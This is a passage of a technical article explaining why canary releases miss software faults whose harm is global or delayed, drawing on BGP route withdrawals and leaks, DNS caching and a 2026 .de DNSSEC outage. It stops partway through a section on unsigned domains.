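# Software changes whose harm is global or delayed, and why canary releases miss them

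## What a canary release can and cannot detect

In a canary release, engineers apply a change to a small share of a running system's machines or users, compare the health of that share with the rest, and expand the release only if the two look alike. The name comes from the canaries that miners carried underground, because gas overcame the birds before it overcame the miners. Large internet companies release software this way many times a day because changes often cause failures. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on how Google ships software, reports that new programs and new settings trigger a majority of the company's incidents.

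A canary release will miss a fault that has no effect until months later, or one that slowly corrupts records while every request appears to succeed. It also can't test a change that reaches all users at once, because no small share of them can receive it first.

### How a change reaches production

Engineers call the machines that serve real users "production", as opposed to test machines. Production receives code, which is the program itself, as well as configuration and data. Configuration is the set of values the program reads as it runs, such as a time limit or a rule about which visitors to block. Data is what the program works on, such as customer records, price lists or tables of suspicious internet addresses. Any of the three can contain a fault, but companies have long guarded against faults in code more carefully than faults in the other two.

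Azure Front Door, the Microsoft network that carries traffic between internet users and its customers' applications, released some kinds of change much faster than others. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) report in *Azure Front Door* that new code took two to three weeks to spread across the network, and that shared security data went out daily in stages with more than 12 hours of waiting. A customer's own settings went worldwide in 5 to 10 minutes, which is normal in that industry. Both of the service's outages in October 2025 came through this fastest route.

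Cloudflare, which runs a similar network, also released software more cautiously than settings. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), new software had to pass several checks before it could serve worldwide traffic, while a new setting reached 90% of servers within seconds. Two such settings caused outages in November and December 2025. Cloudflare uses this speed to get ahead of attackers, but it concluded that it rarely needs to move that fast. By May 2026 it was sending most of its internal configuration changes out gradually too.

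In a staged rollout, engineers release a change in steps, each wider than the last, and after each step a person or an automated system decides whether to continue. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the order Microsoft's cloud division follows: a staging environment, a canary group, a pilot, a lightly used region, a busier region, and then the remaining regions in two halves. This is meant to limit the blast radius, meaning the users, machines or data that a faulty change can harm.

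Between steps, the change stays under observation for a period called the bake time. Graphite's *How Amazon deploys code*, which quotes Amazon's own account, reports that Amazon's cloud pipelines typically wait at least an hour after the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first regional wave. Amazon also requires a minimum amount of traffic, such as 100 requests to a particular function, because waiting doesn't test the new code if nobody uses it.

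The bake time ends with the health gate, an automatic check of errors, crashes or response times. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes one that every code and configuration change at Meta must pass. Each check pairs a measurement with a limit. Some limits are fixed, such as an error rate below 1%. Others compare the changed machines with a matching group of unchanged ones, which works better for subtle faults because daily and weekly swings in traffic affect both groups alike. If the change fails the gate, most of Meta's pipelines automatically return the machines to the previous version (a rollback).

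### An ordinary release, with numbers

Suppose a shop's website answers a million requests an hour, and 1 request in 10,000 fails for reasons unconnected with any release. A new version has a fault that makes a further 1 request in 1,000 fail. The company puts it on 1% of the servers for an hour, so the canary handles 10,000 requests. The chance that the fault shows itself at least once is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.99995,

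and the expected number of extra failures is ten.

Someone watching the whole site would miss the fault, because the hour's errors rise only from about 100 to about 110. Splitting the errors by version reveals it, with about 11 errors per 10,000 requests on the canary and 1 per 10,000 elsewhere. In Google's example of a more severe fault, a canary that takes 5% of traffic and fails a fifth of it raises the overall error rate to only 1%.

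A single canary error doesn't show that a release is faulty, because sound versions also fail occasionally. If the gate stops any release with five or more canary errors, it will wrongly stop about one sound release in 270 and let this faulty one through about 1.5% of the time. When it stops the faulty release, the servers go back to the old version, and the fault has caused about ten failed requests, compared with a thousand if the release had run on every server for the same hour.

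The calculation assumes that the canary's requests resemble everyone else's, which may not be true. Performance faults typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at a quiet hour can miss them. A fault that affects one request in a million has about a 1% chance of appearing among the 10,000 requests a canary might handle.

Canary releases still catch many failures. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf, the system that monitors Microsoft's cloud rollouts, caught 155 critical failures early in eight months, and that most catastrophic faults there appear within an hour of the rollout. *Canary analysis*, by Davidovich and Chamley, cites an estimate from the navigation company Waze that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents. This is only a rough guide, because it is the company's own estimate in an article promoting a release tool, but even if it is right, canary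 releases would not prevent the other three quarters.

### The four conditions

The shop's release went well because four things were true:

1. The harm stayed in the slice, meaning the small share of machines or users that had the change.
2. The harm appeared during the bake time.
3. The harm showed in the signals that the gate measured.
4. A rollback undid the harm, or at least ended it.

If a canary server writes a malformed record to a database that the whole fleet reads, servers that never received the change will fail as well. The canary and the control (the unchanged machines) then get worse together, so the difference between them stays near zero and the comparison misses the harm. *Canary analysis* (2018) explains that Google's comparison service tests only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. Google therefore advises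 teams to keep fixed limits alongside the comparison.

A change can also harm a service other than the one being changed. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on experiments that run against live systems, describes a case in which engineers tested a candidate version by replaying recorded requests. The requests repeatedly triggered an old defect in a ranking service that the candidate relied on. Alarms fired quickly, but they identified only the ranking service, not the upstream experiment. Meta now runs the health checks of a service's critical dependencies as well as its own, which should help in such cases. These checks don't help when a change can't be limited to part of the system, as with the 2021 routing change that made all of Facebook's services unreachable for six hours.

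**Harm that comes after the bake time.** A memory leak that needs two days to fill a server will pass a one-hour gate. Li and colleagues describe a real slow fault, which Gandalf detected more than 32 hours after the rollout. Even a short delay can hide the harm if the rollout is quick. On 29 October 2025, a faulty customer configuration spread through every stage of Azure Front Door and passed each health check. The crash came a few minutes later, in a clean-up task that ran after the servers had reported success.

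The worst version of this is a dormant fault, which is already in production but does nothing until some event, its trigger, occurs. Often the trigger affects every machine at once. For example, a certificate that expires at midnight fails at the same second on every machine that uses it, so a canary group gives no early warning.

Microsoft's email and office services went down on 12 November 2026 in much this way. In July, Microsoft had shipped a fix to the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to those services. The fix contained a defect that could lock up the servers under load. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix*, reports that Microsoft's laboratories had tested it on less powerful machines, where the defect was less likely to appear. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect was triggered when planned maintenance had reduced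 capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak, a combination Microsoft considers normal. As servers stopped responding, automatic systems moved their traffic to the ones still working, until more than 80% of the gateway was unresponsive. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, counts 74 affected countries. A canary in July would almost certainly have looked healthy, even under close monitoring.

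**Harm that no signal records.** A release that rounds every stored price down by a penny returns a success code each time, so errors, crashes and response times all stay normal. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in a production system that runs AI agents, found that people discovered about 70% of them by reading the system's output, in one case by noticing that a daily digest looked shallow. The study covers a single system and deliberately excludes anything the automated tests had caught, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about faults in general. It does show that faults of this kind are usually found by people reading the output, not by a health gate.

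**A rollback cannot undo some kinds of harm.** If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them, so rolling back breaks a working system. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* gives this example, and Amazon's engineers call such steps one-way doors. A one-way change is one that nobody can undo, or that would be nearly as bad to undo as the harm itself.

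There may also be no safe version to roll back to. Azure Front Door kept a "last known good" copy, the most recent configuration recorded as healthy, for automatic rollback. On 29 October the faulty configuration had passed every check, so the system saved it as the last known good. In the Microsoft outage a year later, one engineer told Stokel-Walker, there was "nothing to roll back". The change was four months old, and engineers had to find the cause and write a fix while the services were down.

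### Onset delay and detection delay

The time between a change and the discovery of its fault has two parts. The onset delay is the time from the change to its first harmful effect, and the detection delay is the time from that effect to someone noticing it. If a fault is found after a week, the change may have done nothing for seven days and then broken something that triggered an alarm within a minute, or it may have done damage from the start without anyone noticing. A canary release catches a fault only if its bake time is longer than the two delays combined.

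When harm takes a long time to appear, better monitoring doesn't solve the problem because there is nothing to measure yet. Engineers can wait longer or make the harm appear sooner. Microsoft did both after the Front Door crash. Servers now process each new configuration completely before they report success, so a fault of that type appears within 10 seconds at every stage. Microsoft also added stages and lengthened bake times, which extended the worldwide rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. For work that runs in long batches, such as video encoding, Google advises running the canary for at least as long as one whole job takes. Gandalf runs a second, slower analysis over 30 days to find faults that did not appear in the first hour. The change may well be everywhere by then, so this limits the harm more than it prevents it.

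When detection is slow, engineers need better signals, and waiting longer helps only if some signal will eventually change. The easiest improvement is to count errors separately for each version, as in the shop's release. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of incidents in services that run AI models, found that rarely used parts of a service and overly permissive alarm limits had delayed detection. Statistical methods can also shorten the delay. If an engineer checks an ordinary significance test every few minutes and stops at the first alarming result, false alarms become more likely with each check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), from Netflix, describes a test that holds the false-alarm rate down however often engineers look, so they can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

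False alarms also lengthen detection because people who receive many of them stop investigating. Meta spent a year cutting its health checks' share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%, and KL and colleagues regard false alarms as the main burden of running the system.

Detection is most of the difficulty with silent failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* reports that they take ten to a hundred times as long to detect as to repair.

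### Which mechanisms break which conditions

The table compares the main types of global or delayed harm with the four conditions. The entries describe the typical case, and every row has exceptions.

| Mechanism | Stays in the slice? | Appears during the bake time? | Shows in the signals? | Can engineers roll it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet route withdrawal or leak | No, other networks react everywhere | Yes, usually within minutes | Yes, unless it cuts off the monitoring too | Yes, if they can still reach the equipment |
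| DNS or DNSSEC error (DNS turns names into network addresses; DNSSEC signs its answers) | No, all users depend on the same records | Partly, since stored old answers hide it for a time | Partly, since some users fail and others do not | Slowly, since wrong answers persist in caches |
| Certificate expiry | No, every copy expires together | No, it comes months later | Yes, once it happens | No, they need a new certificate |
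| Calendar bugs and overflowing counters, including the years 2000 and 2038 | No, clocks agree everywhere | No, unless the date falls inside it | Often, though a wrong date can be silent | Rarely, since the old version often has the same bug |
| Dormant fault set off by later data | No, if the data goes to all machines | No, the code passes first | Usually, as crashes | Sometimes, by withdrawing the data |
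| Schema migration (a change to a database's structure) or slow data corruption | No, if machines share the database | Often not | Often not | The code yes, the altered data often not |
| Bulk deletion | No, if the data is shared | Sometimes only when someone next needs the data | Often not, since the deletion succeeded | Only from a backup or a grace period |

The condition in the first column fails in every row, but for different reasons. With expiry and calendar bugs, the change may have gone out in careful stages, but the trigger takes effect regardless of those stages. Routing is the simplest case because the harm is immediate and obvious, yet a canary still fails because a route announced to the internet does not stay on 1% of it.

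## Route withdrawals and leaks in internet routing

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, including those of phone companies, universities and firms such as Facebook. Each network is an autonomous system, identified by a number such as 32934 for Facebook or 13335 for Cloudflare. Each one announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the neighbours pass this on, with no central map of routes. Within seconds, a message from one router can change where routers on other continents send their traffic. An engineer who alters such a message on a single machine may therefore affect routing worldwide.

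### How routes spread

The networks exchange these messages in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Each message concerns a block of consecutive addresses, called a prefix. The prefix 129.134.30.0/24, one of Facebook's, covers the 256 addresses that share their first 24 binary digits with 129.134.30.0. A /17 prefix covers the 32,768 addresses that share their first 17 digits. Where two prefixes overlap, routers use the route for the smaller, more specific one.

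Facebook announces a block to its neighbours. Each neighbour adds its own number to the front of the path and announces the block to its own neighbours, so every announcement lists the networks that traffic would cross. Most networks receive announcements for the same block along several paths. They choose by their own commercial rules and usually take the shortest path when those rules rank several equally. A router discards any path that already contains its network's number, because following it would send traffic in a circle.

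A withdrawal is a message that removes a route to a block of addresses. A network that receives one and has no other path drops traffic for those addresses.

Several sites can also announce the same block, which is called anycast. Traffic goes to whichever site is nearest in routing terms, so a company can serve Paris from Paris and Tokyo from Tokyo with a single address. Operators can also easily retire a broken site by withdrawing its announcement, which sends its users to the next nearest site.

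### Path hunting

Withdrawals take longer to spread than announcements. Suppose network E reaches the internet only through D, while A, B and C each connect to D and to one another. Now suppose the link between D and E fails.

1. D withdraws E's block from A, B and C.
2. A still holds the path it heard earlier from B, which runs B–D–E. A switches to it and announces the new path. B and C do the same with paths they heard from each other or from A.
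3. These announcements cross. Each network discards the ones that contain its own number, switches to whatever remains, such as C–B–D–E, and announces again.
4. When a network runs out of paths, it sends a withdrawal of its own.

Every path the routers tried ended at the same dead link, between D and E. BGP has no message for reporting that a link is down. D can withdraw only the route it announced itself, and the copies that B and C passed on earlier stay in use until something replaces them. Engineers use the term "path hunting" for the way routers try these outdated routes one after another.

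A timer prolongs path hunting, the search for alternative routes after a withdrawal. To limit the number of messages, a router waits a minimum time between successive announcements to the same neighbour. The standard recommends 30 seconds, and routers shorten the wait at random by up to a quarter, so each round of hunting can take about 26 seconds.

In *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (2001), Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues measured how long routes took to settle after a change, injecting more than 250,000 route changes through five commercial providers over two years. About 70% of new announcements settled within 90 seconds, but only 5% of withdrawals did. More than 40% of withdrawals were still fluctuating after three minutes, and a few were after nearly fifteen. In *Quantifying Path Exploration in the Internet*, Oliveira, Zhang and colleagues studied ordinary events across the whole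 routing table in January 2006 and found shorter delays, averaging 45 seconds for a new route and 116 for a withdrawn one.

The most recent figures come from Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025). Its engineers withdrew a small test block while a larger block that covered it stayed up. Most major networks needed around six minutes to fall back to the larger block, and in other cases the wait exceeded ten. On IPv6, the newer addressing system, the longest delay in major networks was just over four minutes. Cloudflare attributes part of the delay to its thousands of connections, which give routers more dead paths to try. When the withdrawal came from a less connected network, the stuck route lasted about 20 seconds. *A First Look into Long-lived BGP Zombies* (Xygkou, Chariton and colleagues, 2025) reports withdrawn routes that persisted in some networks for weeks or months.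 These studies measured different events, so they don't show whether the internet has become slower since 2001, but all of them found withdrawals that took minutes or longer to settle.

Repairing a mistaken withdrawal is quicker, because the repair is a new announcement. APNIC's *The speed of BGP network propagation* (2019) timed announcements made in London. Through one carrier, the route reached measuring points around the world in about two seconds. Through the slowest, it took 18 seconds to reach any of them and about 30 more to reach them all. At those speeds, new announcements could have restored Facebook's routes in a minute or so in October 2021. The outage lasted about six hours because the engineers couldn't get to the equipment.

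### Facebook, 4 October 2021

Facebook's data centres connect to each other through a private network, the backbone. Engineers often take part of it offline to repair a fibre, add capacity or update a router's software. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the backbone's capacity. According to the company's account, quoted in Popular Science's *Facebook has an explanation for its massive Monday outage*, someone issued a command during routine maintenance that was intended to assess the global backbone's available capacity, but it took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug.

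That cut the data centres off from one another, and the next step cut them off from everyone else. Facebook's DNS servers, which provide the address of facebook.com, were set to withdraw the routes to themselves if they could not reach the data centres. This makes sense when one server has a bad connection, since users then go to a healthy one. On 4 October all the servers lost the data centres together and withdrew their routes, so nobody could reach them even though they were still running. Ethan Katz-Bassett, a network researcher at Columbia University, told Popular Science that the behaviour might be acceptable when one router has a problem but disconnects everything when they all do.

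The withdrawals were visible from outside Facebook. *Facebook Outage Analysis* (Medina, 2021) places them at about 15:39 UTC and notes that some networks would have seen them almost at once and others up to ten minutes later. Cogent, a large carrier, had routes to 309 Facebook address blocks at noon and 259 at 16:00, and nearly all the missing blocks covered DNS servers. The route to one larger block, a /17 that also covered half of the DNS servers, never disappeared, but traffic that followed it got no further than Facebook's edge. Medina also saw connection errors just before DNS failed and again after it came back. This fits the company's statement that the backbone failed first, and it means that keeping the DNS routes up would not have kept the service up.

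The Facebook outage also affected other companies. Apps and people kept retrying, and Martinho and Strickx reported in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* that DNS resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, were handling 30 times as many queries as usual.

Facebook's engineers would normally have logged in remotely and reversed the change, but with the backbone down they had no network path to the data centres. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages. Companies keep a second, "out-of-band" network for such failures, but Facebook's failed as well, and TechTarget notes that the company did not explain why. Facebook then had to send people to the data centres. Getting in and working on the routers took time, because Facebook designs its data centres to be hard to enter and its routers to be hard to modify even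 with physical access.

After the backbone was restored, the engineers brought services back gradually, because turning everything on at once risked power surges and new crashes. Martinho and Strickx saw routing activity resume at about 21:00 UTC, and facebook.com resolved again at 21:20. Medina puts the end of the incident at about 22:45, when most users could connect. These different end points explain why some accounts say the outage lasted six hours and others seven.

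Facebook has not published the command that caused the outage or the bug in its audit tool. Facebook (2021) first blamed "a faulty configuration change", in a statement that CircleID's *Numerous Lessons We Can Learn From the Facebook Outage and Its Mistakes* (2021) called vacuous. A spokesman asked about the audit tool for Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* had nothing to add to the company's second, fuller post. On a mailing list for network operators, Hank (2021) asked whether anyone could guess the command.

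The best clue to the cause is the title of a conference talk by a Meta engineer, *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Draining a router means moving traffic off it before maintenance, so the title suggests that an ordinary step, harmless on one router, ran on all of them at once. Outsiders have inferred the other explanations. ThousandEyes' *4 Reasons Facebook Went Down So Badly Last Week* argues that central control of the backbone had created a single point of failure. That seems right given what one command did, but Facebook has not described the design in enough detail to confirm it. The popular story that staff could not enter the buildings because their badges depended on the dead network has weaker support, since Popular Science reports it as a computer scientist's speculation.

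### A leak from one router

A route leak mostly harms other people's services, whereas Facebook's outage mostly harmed its own. Whether passing on a route counts as a leak depends on who pays whom. A customer network pays a provider to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet, while peers exchange traffic between their own customers free of charge. By convention, a network passes a route it learned from a provider or a peer only to its customers. If it leaks the route to another provider or peer, it is offering to carry traffic between two networks that pay it nothing, often over links too small for the load. A hijack differs from a leak in that a network announces someone else's addresses as its own.

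*Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (Herdes and Strickx, 2026) explains how Cloudflare caused a leak. The company no longer needed to send some of its Bogotá data centre's traffic through Miami, so an engineer's change deleted the list of Bogotá addresses from the rules that decide which routes a Miami router announces to the outside. One of those rules had allowed the router to announce internal routes only if they were on the Bogotá list. Without the list, the rule allowed it to announce all internal routes. On that make of router, "internal" covers every route that the company's own routers pass to one another, including routes learned from peers.

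At 20:25 UTC the automation applied the change to the router, which began sending Cloudflare's neighbours routes to networks such as Meta's. Lumen, one of Cloudflare's providers, accepted the routes and passed them on. Traffic that should not have gone through Miami arrived there and congested the links to Atlanta. Cloudflare's firewalls accept only traffic for its own services and customers, so they dropped the rest, up to about 12 gigabits per second. The network team began investigating at 20:40, and an operator reversed the change by hand at 20:50. The incident affected only IPv6 traffic.

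One router is about as small as a canary can be. The harm began at once and the rollback worked, but the release still failed because the harm spread beyond the canary. Cloudflare's own users had packet loss and delays, while the firewalls discarded the traffic of people on other networks, which had changed nothing and could not roll the change back. A health gate on Cloudflare's services would probably have detected the congestion but missed the discarded traffic, because the firewalls were working as intended.

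Undoing a leak is also slower than undoing a mistaken withdrawal. The rules of networks that took the leaked path ranked it above the proper one, so these networks have to fall back to a path they ranked lower. Such moves took about 70 seconds on average in Oliveira and colleagues' 2006 data.

Leaks remain fairly common. Cloudflare's *A closer look at a BGP anomaly in Venezuela* describes one from 2 January 2026 that came in bursts about an hour apart. It was more likely an accident than an attempt to eavesdrop, because the network responsible had made its own path look longer and so less attractive. Internet Society's *Beyond Their Intended Scope* describes another leak, in which a company that protects customers against traffic floods briefly drew traffic from around the world through Bucharest. It adds that better routing hygiene now contains many such leaks. Withdrawals can also harm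 networks that did not cause them. On 20 February 2026, a Cloudflare change withdrew address blocks that belonged to its customers, as Tuber and Trumic (2026) report in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*.

### What the standard defences catch

Network operators have three long-standing defences, and each checks something different.

**Route filters** list the blocks that a network will accept from a neighbour or send to it. If a small customer owns ten blocks, its provider can list those ten and ignore anything else the customer announces. This works less well between large networks, whose lists are long and change constantly. A filter on outgoing routes also cannot protect against a change to the filter itself, which is what went wrong in Miami. Cloudflare's fix was to put a separate mark on every route that arrives from a peer or provider, and to refuse to announce any marked route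 to another peer or provider, whatever the other rules say. It is also adding an automatic check for rules that a deletion has left empty. In July 2022, engineers at Rogers, a Canadian carrier, removed a filter, and the resulting flood of routes took down its network.

Prefix limits cap the number of address blocks that a neighbour may announce. If a neighbour normally announces 400 and the limit is 500, a leak of 50,000 routes exceeds the limit and closes the connection, but a leak of 60 gets through. Closing the connection also cuts off the 400 legitimate routes, so operators set the limit above the usual number, which allows small leaks.

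**Origin validation** checks which network started a route announcement. The holder of an address block publishes a signed record of which network may originate it, and routers that check these records reject announcements of the block from any other origin. This catches mistyped addresses and many hijacks. It would not have stopped the January leak, because Meta was the origin of Meta's routes and the fault was in the middle of the path.

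Two newer mechanisms do check the middle of a route's path. In the first, the two ends of a connection declare whether they are customer, provider or peer, and routers mark routes that may go only to customers. Herdes and Strickx describe this as the only protection against causing a leak that works even if a company's own routing rules are wrong. In the second, each network publishes a signed list of its providers, so that distant networks can reject a path that no legitimate set of relationships would produce. As of January 2026, Cloudflare was testing router makers' versions of the first and encouraging wider adoption of the second.

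All of these defences inspect announcements, so they would not have helped Facebook, which withdrew its own address blocks. A network is always entitled to do that, and other networks have no grounds for refusing.

### Staging a routing change

Anycast lets operators stage some routing changes by site. They can withdraw one site's routes, check that other sites are serving its users, and move on to the next, as long as the remaining sites have enough capacity. Other changes cause problems when only a small share of sites has them.

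An APNIC article by the engineer Ben Cox describes a company that steered traffic by repeating its own network number in the path of some routes, which made them look longer than they were. During maintenance, one router lost this padding and so offered the shortest path. Traffic from around the world shifted to it and overloaded the site almost instantly. The company then decided to remove the padding everywhere, and had to consider what would happen if the rollout stopped partway. If most routers had changed, the few that had not would lose traffic to their neighbours, which is tolerable. If only a few had changed, as at the start of a canary release, those few would attract everyone's traffic, as in the original accident.

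Where to test a routing change first depends on which way it pushes traffic. If it pushes traffic away, one site is a fair test. If it draws traffic in, the first site may take load from the whole world, so a spare block of addresses with no users is a safer trial. Cloudflare used spare blocks for its withdrawal tests. It also advises customers who are moving a block off its network to announce it at the same size from the new location, wait a few minutes, and only then withdraw the old route. Routers then have a valid path throughout and little reason to hunt for another.

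Staging a release by site works only if sites fail separately, and sites that share a controller can fail together. Large companies still have good reasons for central control, because a network whose routers choose routes independently can pass through awkward intermediate states during a big change. *Centralium* (Lin, Gawish and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta system that adds central planning to distributed routing for data centre migrations. But a controller that can reach every router can also break every router, even when the sites are physically separate. Cloudflare's public DNS resolver became unreachable worldwide in July 2025 when one configuration refresh withdrew its addresses from every site.

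Google had the same problem in one region in 2019. According to Medina, a maintenance operation took down all of the region's network controllers. The region's routes stayed up, so traffic kept arriving and was dropped at Google's edge. The outage lasted about four hours, partly because engineers had to reach the controllers through the network that the controllers managed.

A company can limit a controller's reach by giving each region its own, and can then rehearse losing a region. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes drills in which engineers cut the power to a region without warning. They began with regions not yet in production and replicas of live ones, moved to the newest and smallest live regions, and finally switched off large ones. Meta can stage these drills like a software rollout because it can lose one region without losing the others.

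Separate controllers would not have fixed the rule in Facebook's DNS servers. Each server made its own decision, but they all followed the same rule and lost the same backbone, so they withdrew their routes together. A server that loses contact with the data centres cannot tell whether others have too. Limiting how many servers may withdraw at the same time would require them to communicate over a network that may have just failed. Servers could instead keep announcing their routes when in doubt, but then a site with a fault of its own would go on attracting users it cannot properly serve.

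## DNS caching and DNSSEC errors

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.de into network addresses. A bad route usually does its damage within minutes, but a bad DNS entry can take a day to reach all the users it will harm, because servers across the internet keep copies of earlier answers. Copies of the bad entry can then remain for another day after the repair.

### How a name becomes an address

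DNS splits names into zones run by different organisations. The root zone lists the servers for top-level domains such as .com and .de. The .de zone lists the servers for example.de, and the owner of example.de lists the addresses of its own machines. The servers that hold the official copy of a zone are called its authoritative servers.

Users' devices rarely contact these servers directly and instead query a resolver run by an internet provider, an employer or a company such as Cloudflare. To find the address of example.de, a resolver with no stored DNS data queries a root server, which refers it to the .de servers. These refer it to the servers for example.de, which supply the address.

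The resolver then caches the answer and the referrals. Each cached record has a time to live (TTL), which *Domain names* (Mockapetris, 1987), one of the founding standards of DNS, defines as a limit on how long a resolver may keep the record. The zone's administrator chooses the value. Twenty-four hours was a common choice for a long time, and some administrators now choose a few minutes.

### Slow exposure and slow repair

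Suppose a company's web address has a TTL of 24 hours and an engineer replaces it with a wrong one. Every resolver that holds the old record goes on using it until its copy expires. If the expiry times are spread evenly over the day, the share of caches that have fetched the wrong record after a time t is

share exposed = t / TTL.

After five minutes this is 5/1,440, or about 0.35%. After an hour it is about 4%, and half the caches are still correct after 12 hours. An engineer who changes the record and sees normal website traffic for five minutes therefore has very little evidence that the change is correct.

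An error that has reached 0.35% of caches differs from a canary release because the engineer cannot choose which caches get it first, and it spreads to the rest without anyone deciding to continue. A rollback also works badly. If the engineer corrects the record after five minutes, no more caches pick up the error, but the 1 in 288 caches that already have it may send users to the wrong address for almost another 24 hours.

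The total harm depends on how long the wrong record stays on the authoritative servers. If it stays for a time T, shorter than the TTL, a share T/TTL of the caches fetch it, and each keeps it for one TTL. The product is T, so if the record was wrong for an hour, the average cache is wrong for an hour, whatever the TTL. A long TTL concentrates the harm in a few caches and makes the error harder to notice, so T tends to grow.

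The formula counts each cache equally, although one large resolver may serve millions of people while another serves an office. Resolvers also immediately fetch any name they have not cached, so visitors to rarely used sites meet an error sooner than the formula predicts. Some resolvers override the TTL. RIPE Labs' *DNS TTL violations in the wild with RIPE Atlas* reports that Amazon's cloud resolvers cut the TTL for the Dutch domain .nl from two days to one minute.

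Resolvers also store negative answers. If someone looks up a new website five minutes before its owner publishes the record, the resolver stores the answer that the name does not exist and returns it to everyone who asks until it expires, even if the site is already up. *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) made this behaviour standard because it saves a great deal of traffic. The zone's administrator sets how long a negative answer may last, separately from the TTLs of ordinary records. Andrews found that limits of one to three hours work well and limits of more than a day cause problems. If a server fails to answer, a resolver may store that failure for at most five minutes.

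The record's TTL therefore determines how fast an accidental deletion spreads, while the lifetime of negative answers determines how long recovery takes. Suppose an engineer deletes a record with a 24-hour TTL and restores it an hour later, and caches keep negative answers for three hours. About 4% of caches will have asked for the record while it was missing, and the last of them will recover three hours after the repair.

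Engineers can test a DNS change without waiting for cached records to expire by querying the authoritative servers directly. If they check the results, they will see a missing record or a mistyped address immediately.

### Signatures and the chain of trust

With ordinary DNS, a resolver has no way to tell a genuine answer from a forged one. DNSSEC, an extension to DNS, adds a digital signature to each set of records. The zone's operator signs with a private key and publishes the matching public key, which resolvers use to check the signature. Resolvers receive the signature with the records, so they can check a cached copy as easily as a fresh one.

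The resolver also has to know that the public key is genuine. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) describes the chain of trust it uses to check this. Resolvers come with the root zone's key built in. The root zone publishes a signed fingerprint of the key for .de, and the .de zone publishes a signed fingerprint of the key for example.de. If any link fails, a resolver that checks signatures must reject the answer and return a general "server failure" error to the user. One bad key near the top of the tree can make millions of correctly configured domains unreachable.

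Most zones use two keys. The key-signing key, whose fingerprint is in the parent zone, signs only the zone's keys. The zone-signing key signs everything else, and operators replace it from time to time in what they call a key rollover:

1. The operator generates a new key pair and publishes the new public key beside the old one.
2. It waits until resolvers have had time to fetch the new public key.
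3. It starts signing with the new private key.
4. It withdraws the old public key once the old signatures have expired from caches.

The wait in step 2, unlike a bake time, tests almost nothing, because nobody is using the new key yet. A mismatch between the key's private and public halves does no harm until step 3. In *Definition and Use of DNSSEC Negative Trust Anchors*, Ebersman, Kumari and colleagues (2015) suspected that rollovers caused many of the validation failures of the time. According to Domain Incite, a domain-industry news site, dozens of top-level domains have had DNSSEC outages since operators signed the root in 2010.

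### The .de outage of 5 May 2026

DENIC, the registry that runs .de, introduced a new signing system in April 2026. It keeps its private keys in several hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign data without revealing the key, spread across two data centres. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) explains that an in-house program was supposed to generate one key pair and load it into every module. Because of a coding error, it generated a separate pair for each module, and all three pairs had the same identifier, 33834.

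The next program in the sequence was designed for three identical key pairs and published one of the public keys. All three modules then signed records, but only one had the matching private key, so only about a third of the signatures were valid.

Before the switch, DENIC tested the new system, paid for an external audit and ran the new system in parallel with the old one. The faulty code generated one key pair per module instead of one in total, but the test environment had only one module, so the result was correct. miek.nl's *denic post mortem critique* (2026), by an engineer who has written many such reports, argues that DENIC could have simulated extra modules in software or bought another one. The critique also notes that DENIC has not explained how three different keys came to share an identifier.

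The new public key appeared on 2 May, and the fault lay dormant for three days. The trigger was the first use of the key for signing. Accounts of when that happened differ:

| Source | Start of the trouble on 5 May (UTC) |
|---|---|
| IANIX, from its own logs and public test records | 19:24 for denic.de, 19:39 for the first failure it saw itself |
| Neuteboom and colleagues at Cloudflare | about 19:30 |
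| heise online, from archived DNS records | 19:43 |
| DENIC | 19:57 |

IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026) and *Problems with .de domains*, from the German technology news site heise online, both suggest that the .de outage started well before the time given in DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved* (2026). DENIC's later time may be when it noticed the outage, but this is a guess because its final report has no timeline.

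DENIC had three tools that continuously checked the live zone, and all three detected the invalid signatures. DENIC says the warnings led to no timely action because they "were not processed correctly", but it has not explained further. The tools examined the zone only after publication, so even a prompt response would have come after the first failures. DENIC updates the zone piece by piece because the zone is large, and it had no complete file to check beforehand. It now plans to validate part of the zone before each release.

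In *de zone serving malformed RRSIGs over NSEC3*, Lind (2026) compared four .de name servers on different networks during the outage and got the same bad signature from each. The error had entered before the servers received their copies, so the change would not have been staged by server by accident either.

Reporting the problem was harder than usual. Kerber (2026), in *de DNSSEC issues?*, told a mailing list of DNS operators that DENIC's mail server was temporarily refusing his email with the error "Domain not found". Facebook's staff had a similar difficulty when the company's 2021 outage disabled their internal tools.

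### Why unsigned domains failed

The .de outage affected domains that did not use DNSSEC, such as amazon.de and spiegel.de, as well as domains that did. In its status notice from 21:28 UTC, *DNSSEC disruption affecting .de domains* (2026), DENIC described the outage as affecting domains that used DNSSEC.

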